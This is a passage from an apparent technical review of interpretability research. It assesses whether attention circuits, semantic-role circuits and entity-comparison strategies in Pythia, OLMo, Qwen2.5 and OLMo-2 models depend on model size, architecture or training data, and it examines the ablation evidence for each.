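For each link, they calculated what share of the total effect came from heads of the expected types. If the model had switched to another method, unclassified heads would have taken a larger share. In every model from 160M to 2.8B, the expected heads' shares stayed fairly stable from when the circuit formed to the end of training. They were above 70% for the link to the output and generally above 50% for the others. The circuit did vary with size, since the 160M model did not use the duplicate-token heads that the larger models used.

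Larger models also had larger circuits, because more heads shared the same role. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks, but it is based on only a few models.

This is strong evidence that one algorithm can persist across a large range of sizes, but it covers only one task in one model family. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could learn, so they were unlikely to find a size threshold. They warn that harder tasks may allow more than one algorithm, in which case small and large models could use different ones.

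### Timing in three 1B models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) extends the timing question to other model families by comparing Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, two open models from another project that were trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that has 7B parameters but uses only about 1B of them for each token.

Besides induction heads, Xu tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is.

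| Model | First checkpoint with three induction heads | First checkpoint where half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6B tokens | 300B tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23B tokens | 264B tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20B tokens | 419B tokens |

Xu concludes that induction heads and sink heads form in separate transitions, 10 to 20 times apart in training tokens for the OLMo models. That gap is between the appearance of the first few induction heads and the halfway point for sinks. In Pythia and OLMoE, some sinks were already present at the checkpoint where three induction heads first appeared, so the two processes may well start together. OLMoE's figure of 20B tokens is only an upper limit, because its developers published no earlier checkpoint.

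The heads that do the copying change during training. In each model, only about a third of the induction heads overlapped between when the circuit formed and the end of training. In Pythia, ablating the early heads that later dropped out lowered copying accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit had just formed, but had no measurable effect at the end of training, by which time those heads had become attention sinks.

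Some of OLMoE's early induction heads instead became duplicate-token heads, and at least one of these still mattered for copying. Searching only for the induction pattern would have missed it. This evidence is weaker because the models got only about 4–5% of the random test sequences right at the end of training, and each model has only one training run. But it fits the turnover that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia-160M.

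### A forecast of when induction heads form

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes a formula for when a circuit will form. The idea is that a circuit with K parts is useless until all of them are in place, so training has to hit on the last missing parts together:

formation rate = sites × attempts × drive × e^(−βK) − destruction

Sites are the heads still available for a role, and attempts are their chances to take one on during training. Drive depends on how common the relevant pattern is in the training data. The constant β is the penalty for each additional part, and destruction is the rate at which training undoes a partly built circuit.

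The previous-token head counts as one part and the full induction circuit as two. If other factors are equal, the circuit should take e^β times as long to appear as the previous-token head. Dong estimated this ratio as 1.241 from five Pythia models, so if the previous-token head appears at step 1,000, the induction head should appear at about step 1,241.

Dong then fixed the ratio, preregistered a tolerance of 25% and tested six more models. All six predictions fell within the tolerance, with a median error of 5%. The ratio in OLMo 1B was 1.244, almost identical to the fixed ratio.

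Fixing the number in advance makes this more convincing than a fit made afterwards, but the test was fairly easy. Five of the six models were Pythia models trained on a version of the data without duplicates, and the sixth was Pythia-1B. Since induction heads form after similar amounts of text throughout the family, guessing the average step might also have done well. The success also doesn't confirm the exponential formula, because Dong measured circuits of two to four parts directly, and a straight line fits about as well over that range.

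Dong also tested the claim that circuits are all-or-nothing. In 32 cases across seven abilities and three model sizes, removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random head left all of it. This result follows partly from the definition, because Dong counted a head as necessary only if removing it destroyed the ability.

By the end of training, ablating any single head in Pythia 410M or 1B left copying accuracy unchanged at 95%, because other heads could do the same work. This matters for circuit thresholds because a researcher who looked only for individually necessary heads would find a copying circuit in the small models but not in the large ones.

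Dong does report an apparent minimum size for few-shot label learning, in which a model has to work out how to label a new example from a few labelled ones in the prompt. Pythia-70M did not learn this in 143,000 training steps. The 160M model learned it at about step 12,400, the 410M model at step 3,933 and the 1B model at step 3,822. The behavioural threshold therefore lies between 70M and 160M parameters, but the lower end depends on a single training run of one model.

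In separate experiments, Dong trained small models further on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. The 70M model formed an induction circuit only when repeated passages made up more than about 27% of the mixture, whereas the 410M model needed about 17%. At 22%, only the larger model would form the circuit, and comparing the two would show a size threshold that more repetition could remove. The exact shares apply only to this setup, which used far less text than normal pretraining.

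### Attention patterns and causal roles

Several of these studies identify heads partly by where they attend. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu tested whether attention patterns are enough to establish what a head does. Xu selected groups of heads in the same three 1B models by their attention patterns, then ablated each group and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads in the same layers. On the indirect object task, all three models ranked the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts. The table gives the share of prompts on which the right name was the model's top answer, and the change in percentage points after each ablation.

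| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads ablated | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Heads with the name-mover pattern ablated | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads with the S-inhibition pattern ablated | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Ablating the apparent name-mover heads slightly helped Pythia 1B, but random ablations in the same layers also helped, by 2.7 points on average, so the difference may be noise. On another task, the model had to recall which of two people lived in which city. Ablating five heads that attended to the right city, four of which were mainly attention sinks, raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86.4%.

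These results are convincing evidence that an attention pattern doesn't establish a causal role, but weaker evidence that Pythia 1B has no working name-mover heads. Ablating only the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy to about 57%. When Xu ablated the apparent name-mover heads as well, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the model on average favoured the wrong name, so the name-mover heads seem to contribute when other heads can't compensate. Xu also selected name-mover heads by attention alone, without Wang and colleagues' test of what the heads copy. Tigges and colleagues, who used that test and measured direct effects on the output, found that name-mover heads were important throughout the Pythia family.

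The most damaging ablation is different in each of the three models, even though they have a similar number of active parameters and all do the task. The stability that Tigges and colleagues found across Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B parameters may therefore come from the models' shared design and data.

### Why sudden learning need not produce a size threshold

In Pythia, induction heads form abruptly during training, after about the same amount of text in models of very different sizes. After 1 billion tokens almost none of the models would have them, and after 10 billion almost all would. At either point, size would not predict which models have them.

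A size threshold could still appear if developers trained larger models on more text. Suppose a developer trains each model on 20 tokens per parameter. A 70M model would stop at 1.4 billion tokens, before induction heads usually form, while a 1B model would continue to 20 billion. The finished models would show a clear jump with size, but training the smaller one for longer might remove the jump.

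Some limits depend on the model itself. An induction head needs two layers, and Pythia-70M failed at both the indirect object task and few-shot label learning even after training on 300 billion tokens. Dong found both the previous-token head and the induction head in the smallest Pythia model tested, so its failures probably come from limits on what it can build on top of copying. The smallest Qwen-3 model in the agent-memory study, at 0.6B parameters, is far above both limits. If a model of that size fails as an agent, it is unlikely to be because it lacks a basic copying circuit.

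## Factual recall and sentence roles: whether circuits concentrate or spread with size

In Pythia, larger models used more heads for the same copying and name-tracking circuits. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh challenges many researchers' assumption that this holds generally and so makes circuits harder to isolate as models grow. Venkatesh also claims that the circuit for recalling facts changes abruptly between 0.5B and 1.5B parameters.

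The claim involves three easily confused properties of a circuit. Presence is whether the model has the circuit, location is where its components are in the stack of layers, and concentration is how few components account for most of its effect. Suppose one model relies on a single head for a task, while another divides the task equally among ten heads. Both have the circuit, but ablating one head at a time would clearly reveal it only in the first. Single-head ablation similarly failed to reveal the copying heads in Pythia 410M and 1B.

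### Standard and grouped-query attention

At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors. The better the current query matches the key at an earlier position, the more attention the head pays to that position. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by attention. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values:

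output of head i = softmax(Q_i K_iᵀ / √d) V_i

Here d is the length of each key, and softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1.

Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. In the formula, K_i and V_i become the keys and values of head i's group. Sharing saves memory because a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set.

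### How many ablations break a task

Venkatesh compared three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models on the task with Mary and John, on copying from random repeated sequences, and on recalling facts. The factual prompts came from a set of 493, such as "The capital of France is", each with a one-token answer.

Venkatesh measured concentration by ablating heads cumulatively, starting with the most important, and counting how many ablations it took for the model to lose 80% of its performance on the task. A low count means a concentrated circuit. For factual recall, he did this once with the facts that each model knew and once with the facts that all three models in the family knew.

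| Model | Names | Copying | Facts this model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 counts are lower in every column, which Venkatesh attributes to grouped-query attention. However, each ablation removes more from a Qwen2.5 model than from a Pythia model. It disables a single head in Pythia, but in Qwen2.5 it zeroes a set of values shared by a group of heads, which disables all six heads in the group in the 1.5B model and all seven in the other two.

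This accounts for the whole difference in name-tracking. One Qwen2.5 ablation disables six or seven heads, while disabling only two to five is enough to disrupt name-tracking in Pythia. Perhaps only one of the Qwen2.5 heads matters, but ablating them together can't show that. The difference in factual recall is harder to explain this way, since two of the Pythia models need at least 36 ablations.

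The Pythia results also show no consistent effect of size. Between 1.4B and 6.9B, the count for the shared facts rises from 50 heads to 93, but the share of heads falls from 13% to 9% because the larger model has 1,024 heads and the smaller one 384. For the facts that each model knew, even the count falls, from 36 to 4. The same two models could therefore support the conclusion that circuits spread with size or that they concentrate. The count for Pythia 160M is 135 of its 144 heads, which looks more like a failed measurement than a real circuit.

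A high count of heads can also mean that the model has backups, like the backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the main ones are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole attention layers. A count of ten could mean that ten heads share a job, or that one head does it and nine can replace it.

Finally, the two families differ in much more than attention, including their training data, tokenisers and training methods. Venkatesh also prompted Pythia with sentences to complete but Qwen2.5 with questions about the facts. He acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it.

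### The claimed transition in factual recall

The claim about size comes from ablating attention in layer 0, the first layer of each Qwen2.5 model.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation (approximate) | 54% | 61% | 67% |
| Accuracy after ablation | 34.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Share of accuracy lost | 36.4% | 97.2% | 92.8% |

The most important head for factual recall is in layer 4 in the 0.5B model but in layer 0 in the two larger models. Venkatesh calls this change a discrete phase transition, but with only one model per size, we can't tell whether it is sudden or just a difference between training runs.

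Accuracy before ablation rises by about the same amount at each step, from 54% to 61% to 67%. So even if the internal change is real, factual recall shows no matching jump.

It is also unclear whether concentration changes, because the paper's text gives eight ablations for the 0.5B model while its table gives one. The circuit becomes more concentrated between 0.5B and 1.5B if the text is right, but if the table is right, all three models have a single bottleneck and only its location changes. The 12.7% accuracy left after ablating layers 0 and 4 together in the 0.5B model favours the text. If that figure is the share of all questions answered correctly, the damage is about 77%, so a single ablation in layer 4 is unlikely to have caused 80% damage.

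The layer 0 bottleneck may not be specific to facts. Every later layer uses information that the early layers prepare, so damaging the early layers may impair whatever the model does. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the effect on ordinary text. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, while deleting one in the middle did little harm. They conclude that the first layer works more like an extension of the token embedding. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) likewise reports that only the first layer was crucial. These experiments removed whole layers, including the MLP, so they don't show that removing attention alone would do as much damage.

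Results from Falcon-H1, a hybrid model that combines attention with a second mechanism for carrying information between positions, support the same conclusion. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing the second mechanism from the first third of the layers cut the MMLU score from 56.8% to 25.5%, which is about chance. Removing it from the last third cut the score only to 53.8%. Removal from the first third also almost eliminated the model's ability to solve math word problems.

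Venkatesh's own results strengthen the doubt. In both the 1.5B and 7B models, the top heads for facts and for name-tracking belong to the same group in layer 0. Recalling the capital of France and working out who received a mango have little in common, so a group that is essential for both probably does something general.

Zeroing a head can also do damage even when the head's output carries no information. If the head adds nearly the same vector whatever the input, later layers may depend on that constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes this problem and avoids it by replacing each head's output with its average. In that study's small model, doing this to the first-layer heads hardly changed the error.

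Venkatesh ran two controls. Ablating other layers of the 1.5B model improved its accuracy on facts, and ablating random middle-layer heads did not hurt performance on the name task. These controls show that layer 0 is unusually important, but not that its importance is specific to factual recall. A better control would ablate the same group and measure the loss on ordinary text. Without that control, the transition is better described as a change in where the models are fragile than as the appearance of a fact circuit.

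### The missing copying circuit in Pythia-160M

Venkatesh also reports that Pythia-160M has no measurable induction circuit, which would mean the circuit first appears between 160M and 1.4B parameters, but other evidence contradicts this.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found heads with the induction attention pattern in all seven Pythia models they studied, from 70M to 6.9B parameters. The pattern was about as strong in the small models as in the large ones. The pattern is only a proxy for a working circuit, as *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) acknowledges, but there is also behavioural evidence. All ten 160M models that Baherwani and colleagues tested could continue a repeated sequence, and Dong found an induction circuit even at 70M.

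In Venkatesh's data, one head in Pythia-160M put 67% of its attention on the right position, yet the model's loss on the copying task was 7.7 higher than chance. On average, it gave the right token about 2,000 times less probability than a random guess would. The lack of a circuit would not by itself make a model that bad. It is more likely that the test was faulty or that something about these random sequences disrupted this particular model. Either way, the test failed to detect a circuit, and that failure is not evidence of a size threshold.

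### Two studies of semantic roles

Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, and where, when and with what. In "The courier delivered the package with the truck", the courier is the agent and the truck is the instrument. An agent program that handles requests about several people or objects depends on getting these roles right.

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied Pythia models with 14M, 410M and 1B parameters and a 1B model from Meta's LLaMA family. They gave the models pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in the words introducing a semantic role. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" should lead to a place, such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" should lead to an instrument, such as "truck". They then estimated how much each connection between components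 contributed to the right answer and kept the 200 strongest.

In Pythia 1B, the resulting circuits had 31 to 36 components, and the top 20 accounted for about 90% of the estimated contribution. This is weak evidence of concentration, because the limit of 200 connections keeps the circuits small, and 20 components are more than half of each one.

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the circuits form by gradual refinement during training. To look for a sudden change, they fitted two straight lines to a measure of concentration over time. For three of the four roles they report in detail, the confidence interval for the turning point ran from step 128 to step 10,000, and for the fourth it ran to step 114,000. They take such wide intervals as evidence against a sharp transition, but noisy data from a limited number of checkpoints could also produce them. The circuits' contribution to behaviour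 changed unevenly. For the beneficiary role (the person for whom someone does something), it rose sharply at step 50,000, then fell and partly recovered.

The overlap score for two models is the number of components among the 30 most important in both, divided by the number among the 30 most important in at least one. Connections have a separate score.

| Models compared | Components shared | Connections shared |
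|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M and 410M | 24% | 11% |
| Pythia 14M and 1B | 29% | 12% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 42% | 17% |
| Pythia 1B and LLaMA 1B | 51% | 14% |

An overlap of 24% means about 12 of the 30 components, and 42% means about 18. The two 1B models shared more components than any two Pythia models did, despite their different designs and training data. This suggests that size itself affects which components a model uses, though the evidence comes from a single pair of models. The result also depends on how components are matched between models with different numbers of layers and heads.

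The task may be simpler than its name suggests. Only the preposition changes, and "with the" makes a tool more likely than an office regardless of the rest of the sentence. In Pythia 1B, the instrument circuit was already necessary at step 32, long before induction heads form. A model that early in training has probably learned little more than which words tend to follow others.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) used a harder task, in which the model reads a question, such as "Who took a walk?", and has to mark the answer in a sentence. They trained four models, with 0.4M to 57M parameters excluding embeddings, on Wikipedia text, then froze the transformer layers and trained only the token embeddings and a simple output layer on the task. The score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, rose smoothly from 36.4% for the smallest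 model to 44.7% for the largest. Models with untrained transformer layers scored 24% to 26%.

In a stricter version, Griffiths and Musolesi also froze every token embedding except that of the separator between question and sentence. The two smaller models did no better than untrained ones, while those with 19M and 57M parameters had a small but statistically significant advantage of about three points. The first test shows no threshold, and the second shows one between 3.2M and 19M parameters. Griffiths and Musolesi think the stricter test may be too restrictive to reveal what the small models have learned, and simple probes of those models support this view.

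The paper measures concentration by ablating each attention layer and MLP layer separately and counting how many account for 80% of the total effect on finding the sentence's agent.

| Model | Components needed | Components in total | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | 2.3 | 4 | 58% |
| 3.2M | 4.7 | 8 | 58% |
| 19M | 6.3 | 12 | 53% |
| 57M | 7.3 | 16 | 46% |
| GPT-2 124M | 11.3 | 24 | 47% |
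| GPT-2 355M | 21.3 | 48 | 44% |

The last column falls as models grow, which means that a smaller share of the model is enough. If every component mattered equally, the share would be 80%, so the larger models are further from an even spread than the smaller ones. Griffiths and Musolesi, who call this share the concentration ratio, conclude the opposite from its fall, that larger models are more distributed. The number of components needed does rise about ninefold, but the total rises twelvefold. The two largest models also come from another developer and had different training data. Venkatesh's Pythia results are ambiguous in the same way, since the count rises and the share falls.

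Their experiments on single neurons are better evidence of spreading. In GPT-2, switching off the neurons most active for agents lowered the score for finding agents by 9.4 percentage points at 124M but only 0.8 at 355M. In Pythia, the score fell by 8.3 points at 70M and 1.5 at 160M, with no clear effect at 410M. Switching off random neurons did almost nothing.

Part of this trend may come from the method, which selects at most 20 neurons per layer regardless of model size. In the researchers' own models, 20 neurons are 4% of a layer at 0.4M parameters but less than 1% at 57M. The trend also reverses for time expressions, where ablating the associated neurons lowered GPT-2's performance by 0.5 points at 124M and 3.9 at 355M. Agent information may well spread out as these models grow, but semantic roles do not all follow the same pattern.

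### A claimed divide near 1B

A broader claim about size concerns representation geometry, meaning the distances between a model's internal vectors for different texts. A language model's last step is the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Weilun Xu (2026) tested whether the distances within each layer align more closely with the directions the unembedding uses than with random directions.

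In seven Pythia models and three from other families, they did. But in models with up to 1,024 numbers per position, the alignment gradually disappeared from the late layers during training, even though predictions kept improving. Models with 2,048 or more kept it. In Pythia, the divide falls between the 410M and 1B models.

Even on this account, the small models still had the structure. A few dominant directions had moved away from those the unembedding reads and were hiding it, and removing the dominant directions restored the alignment. The divide therefore reflected what the measure could detect.

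Xu has since rewritten the paper and no longer argues for a size divide. The November 2026 version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, reports that in all ten models tested, from 70M to 8B, small changes along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least alter the prediction several times as much as random changes of the same length. The rewrite doesn't refute the size divide, but the divide is a poor basis for choosing a model now that its author no longer defends it.

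Other work on geometry also gives little support to a general size threshold. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found the same sequence of three training phases in Pythia and OLMo models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) attributes differences in geometry mainly to training choices such as batch size. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that parameter count alone weakly predicts a different geometric property, and that model family, topic and layer matter more.

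### How architecture can look like size

Comparing models within one family removes many differences in training data, but it does not isolate size. The two Pythia models on either side of Xu's divide differ in shape as well:

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 16 |
| Numbers per position | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Attention heads in total | 384 | 128 |
| Numbers per head | 64 | 256 |

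The 1B model is wider but shallower and has a third as many heads, so any difference between the two models could come from one of these changes instead of the number of parameters.

Yin and Steinhardt found a probable example of a difference in architecture that looks like an effect of size. Besides induction heads, they studied function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown by the examples in a prompt. If a researcher scrambles the answers in those examples and then inserts the heads' usual output, the model can often still do the task. Across 12 models, the strength of these heads had no clear trend with size, but the strongest were in Pythia 1B and 1.4B. These two models have unusually wide heads for their size, with 256 and 128 numbers per head, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that this width is the reason. Someone who tested only the 410M and 1B models could easily mistake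 the difference between them for a size threshold.

Size may still matter for how much a model relies on induction heads. At 70M parameters, ablating induction heads and ablating function-vector heads did similar damage to learning from examples. In models above 1B parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads, as long as the function-vector heads stayed intact. So a copying circuit can be present at every size while its importance for a particular task changes. A study that only checks whether the circuit exists, or only counts its heads, would miss this change.

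## Comparing two entities: models that keep a shortcut and models that learn the task

Looking inside a model is one way to find out which method it relies on. Another is to ask questions to which different methods give different answers. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, did this with questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" A model could choose its answer in three ways:

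| Strategy | Information used | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | France has 211.5M mentions in the training text, Brazil 67.3M | France |
| Position | France comes first in the question | France, if the model prefers the first name |
| True value | France covers 0.55M km², Brazil 8.51M km² | Brazil |

A model that tends to pick the last country named would get this question right by luck, but get it wrong if the order were reversed.

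### How a regression separates the strategies

Chan and colleagues studied OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers published the training text along with many checkpoints. They could therefore count how often each country's name had appeared by the time of each checkpoint. They asked each checkpoint about pairs of countries, always in both orders, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which country the model would choose, whether or not it was right:

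chance of choosing the first country = σ(b + w₁ log(mentions₁ / mentions₂) + w₂ log(area₁ / area₂))

The function σ turns the sum into a probability. The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how closely the choices follow frequency and area. The constant b measures the preference for a position, because it is the only term that doesn't change sign when the countries swap places.

The researchers then removed one term at a time, refitted the regression and measured how much less accurately it predicted the model's choices. They call this loss the drop-one accuracy. For a model that always chooses the first country, the full regression predicts every choice correctly. Without the position term b, its accuracy is at most 50%, so the drop-one accuracy for position is 50 points.

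Asking each question again with the two people in reverse order is a simple check on this measure. After training on 84 billion tokens, the 32B model had a drop-one accuracy for position of 32.7 points on questions about which of two people was born more recently. For 72.5% of the pairs, it chose the second person named both times.

Drop-one accuracy is less reliable for telling frequency from area. Larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so when one term is dropped from the regression, the other can partly replace it. The measure may therefore understate how much a model uses either.

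### Four sizes of OLMo-2

In all four OLMo-2 models, frequency was briefly the best predictor at the start, and then position was. Area later became the best predictor, but only in the two larger models.

| Model | Switch to the correct method | Tokens read by the end of main pretraining | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Never | 4.0 trillion | 60.9% |
| 7B | Never | 3.9 trillion | 64.7% |
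| 13B | About 1 trillion tokens | 5.0 trillion | 74.4% |
| 32B | About 400 billion tokens | 5.0 trillion | 84.5% |

Judged by their behaviour, models therefore start using the correct method somewhere between 7B and 13B parameters. The smaller models' shorter training doesn't explain this, because the 7B model was trained on almost four times as much text as the 13B model needed. But each size was trained only once, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the random seed can determine whether a small model learns a task at all.

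The final accuracies have no comparable jump, and accuracy can stay nearly the same even when a model changes strategy. The 7B model scored 65.1% at its first public checkpoint, when it mostly followed frequency, and 64.7% at its last, when it mostly followed position.

A model that used only position would score exactly 50%, because every pair appears in both orders. The 7B model must therefore get some of its answers right by using something else, either frequency or some knowledge of area that the regression can't separate from frequency. Chan and colleagues conclude that the two smaller models never learn the task, which is probably too strong for the 7B model.

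The threshold also applies only to country area. Across nine kinds of comparison, each asked in two directions (such as larger and smaller), frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 cases at the 32B model's first checkpoint. The phases then mostly came in the same order, but the model did not reach the correct method on every task. At the end of main pretraining, it still chose the first-named university for 37% of pairs when asked which had more students.

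The evidence for all three strategies is behavioural. Chan and colleagues did not trace a circuit for any of them, so their study does not establish the model size at which a circuit appears. It also leaves open whether the position preference comes from induction heads. They did test whether population or GDP could be a proxy for area, and found that frequency, position and the true value gave the best fit.

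### Having the numbers without using them

The smaller models could fail because they don't know the areas or because they don't use what they know. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by asking ten fully trained models, including three from the OLMo-2 family, for each entity's number as well as the comparison. The questions covered ten attributes, such as river length and building height.

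The numbers a model stated for two entities usually implied a more accurate comparison than its direct answer. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B's numbers even ranked entities more accurately than those of some much larger models, but the two models did worse when asked to compare the entities directly. For the smallest models, a regression using only order, popularity and word associations predicted their choices better than their own numbers did. The 32B models relied on their numbers more when those numbers were accurate, but the 7B and 8B models did not.

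Missing knowledge therefore explains at most part of the problem at 7B, and a different prompt may help. When Lehmann and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before answering, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. The gain was limited partly because the models often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

### The same model with more practice

Chan and colleagues trained 163M-parameter models from scratch to test whether training data determines which strategy a model ends up using. Each model trained for two passes over about 1 billion tokens, or 7,560 steps. They replaced a small share of the ordinary training text with sentences that gave correct answers in the test's format: "By total area, among the two countries A and B, the larger country is", followed by the answer.

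| Share of task sentences | Correct method appears | Position phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Lasts until the end |
| 0.01% | Never | Lasts until the end |
| 0.1% | At about 2,500 steps | Short |
| 1% | Within the first 1,000 steps | None |

The frequency phase was nearly identical in all four conditions, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. It depended on how unevenly the names were distributed. With ordinary text selected to mention all countries about equally often, the phase was much weaker and the model learned the task sooner. This selection also changed the topics of the text, which may have contributed to the effect.

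With enough training on the task, a 163M model learned a method that OLMo-2 7B, which is 43 times larger, did not learn from ordinary text. This is strong evidence that the 7B–13B threshold is not a minimum size for the task. It doesn't show that the small model is better at comparing countries in general, because it was trained on the exact wording of the test.

The small model may also have learned something simpler than looking up two areas and comparing them. The practice sentences never state an area, so a model could learn just a rough ranking of countries from them. Chan and colleagues withheld 20% of the pairs from training at the 1% level, and the model's answers followed area about as closely on those pairs as on the rest, which rules out memorised pairs as the whole explanation. But every country still appeared in other pairs, so a model that had learned only a ranking would also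 pass this test.

### How data moves a size threshold

Chan and colleagues varied the data at only one model size, so their experiment can't show how far a threshold moves. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) varied both the data and the model size. They trained models of 14M to 410M parameters on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. The biographies made up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the mixture. At each share, small models recalled almost nothing, and accuracy rose rapidly to above 60% once the models passed a certain size. That size was smaller when the share of biographies was larger.

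Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training puts it wherever it reduces the average loss most. Web text offers large gains at first and smaller ones later. Each memorised fact offers a fixed gain, which depends on how often the fact appears. A small model therefore does best by spending all its capacity on web text, and facts become worth storing only in a model large enough for the gains from web text to have fallen below that level. In the simplest version of the theory,

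threshold size ∝ (1 / (r × p))^(1 / (1 + α))

where r is the share of biographies in the mixture, p is how often each fact appears within that share, and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, so halving r should raise the threshold size by a factor of about 1.7. A separate experiment on how often a model must see a fact to learn it gave an exponent of 1.15 instead of the predicted 1.28, which would make the factor 1.8.

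Longer training did not remove this threshold, though it might for the copying circuits in Pythia. A 70M model whose training data was 20% biographies still recalled almost nothing after 16 times the usual training, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Removing half of the biographies while keeping their total share of the data the same did help, because each remaining one appeared twice as often, and a 410M model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37%.

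Recalling biographies is mainly memorisation, but the same pattern appeared when models had to calculate the slope between two points. The theory also fits the entity comparisons, which are rare in ordinary text and which only larger models learn to make.

The share of training data a model needs to learn a task varies widely between tasks. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) trained 124M-parameter models on 100M tokens of web text with added examples of particular grammar rules. For one rule about reflexive pronouns such as "himself", adding about 30 examples (0.01% of the data) raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%. At 1%, the model scored 78.9%, while Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens of ordinary data, scored 49.6%. On another rule about reflexive pronouns, accuracy stayed at or below chance even at 1%. We therefore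 can't use the 0.1% that was enough for comparing countries to estimate how many examples a model needs for other abilities, such as tool use in an agent.

### A smaller model that skips the shortcut

In the entity comparisons, larger models stopped using the shortcut. Li and Webb found the opposite in a task where models continued ABA and ABB patterns. The 0.53M model learned the rule directly, while the 85.9M model first relied on a statistical shortcut.

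Li and Webb attribute this to the small model's lack of room for the shortcut. In the larger model, a small vocabulary keeps the shortcut workable for longer, which delays learning the rule. With a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, the large model learned the rule as soon as it became accurate. Variety in the data mattered more than the type of network, since even a simple network without attention learned the rule in all five runs with a vocabulary of 10,000.

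A lack of room to memorise may not be why small models learn the general rule, however. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The smaller models learned the rule without memorising the examples first, even when their estimated capacity was large enough to memorise them all. Larger models memorised first because they memorised faster. The size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule closely tracked the size at which models began to memorise first, but was typically about 48% higher.

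Speed could also explain Li and Webb's result. The 85.9M model reached high accuracy with its shortcut in fewer steps than the 0.53M model needed to learn the rule, so the small model may have been too slow to find the shortcut first. The comparison is imperfect because Li and Webb's shortcut worked on new prompts, so it was not plain memorisation.

The pattern task and the entity comparisons differ in how much else the model has to learn. Li and Webb's models were trained only on the pattern task, so even 0.53M parameters were enough to learn the rule, and the larger model's extra capacity mainly gave it another way to succeed. OLMo-2 had to learn about everything else from trillions of tokens, which included few direct comparisons of countries. Its position shortcut was also much worse than the statistical solution, which got 95% of the patterns right.

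The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which compares models trained only on addition in a wrap-around number system with models also trained on subtraction problems with random answers, which can only be memorised. With the random problems included, a model had to be about 1,570 times larger before it learned to add. The exact factor comes from the best of three runs at each size and means little outside this toy task, but the result shows that the model size needed to learn a rule can depend heavily on what else the model has to learn.

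## Planning a word ahead in Qwen-3 models

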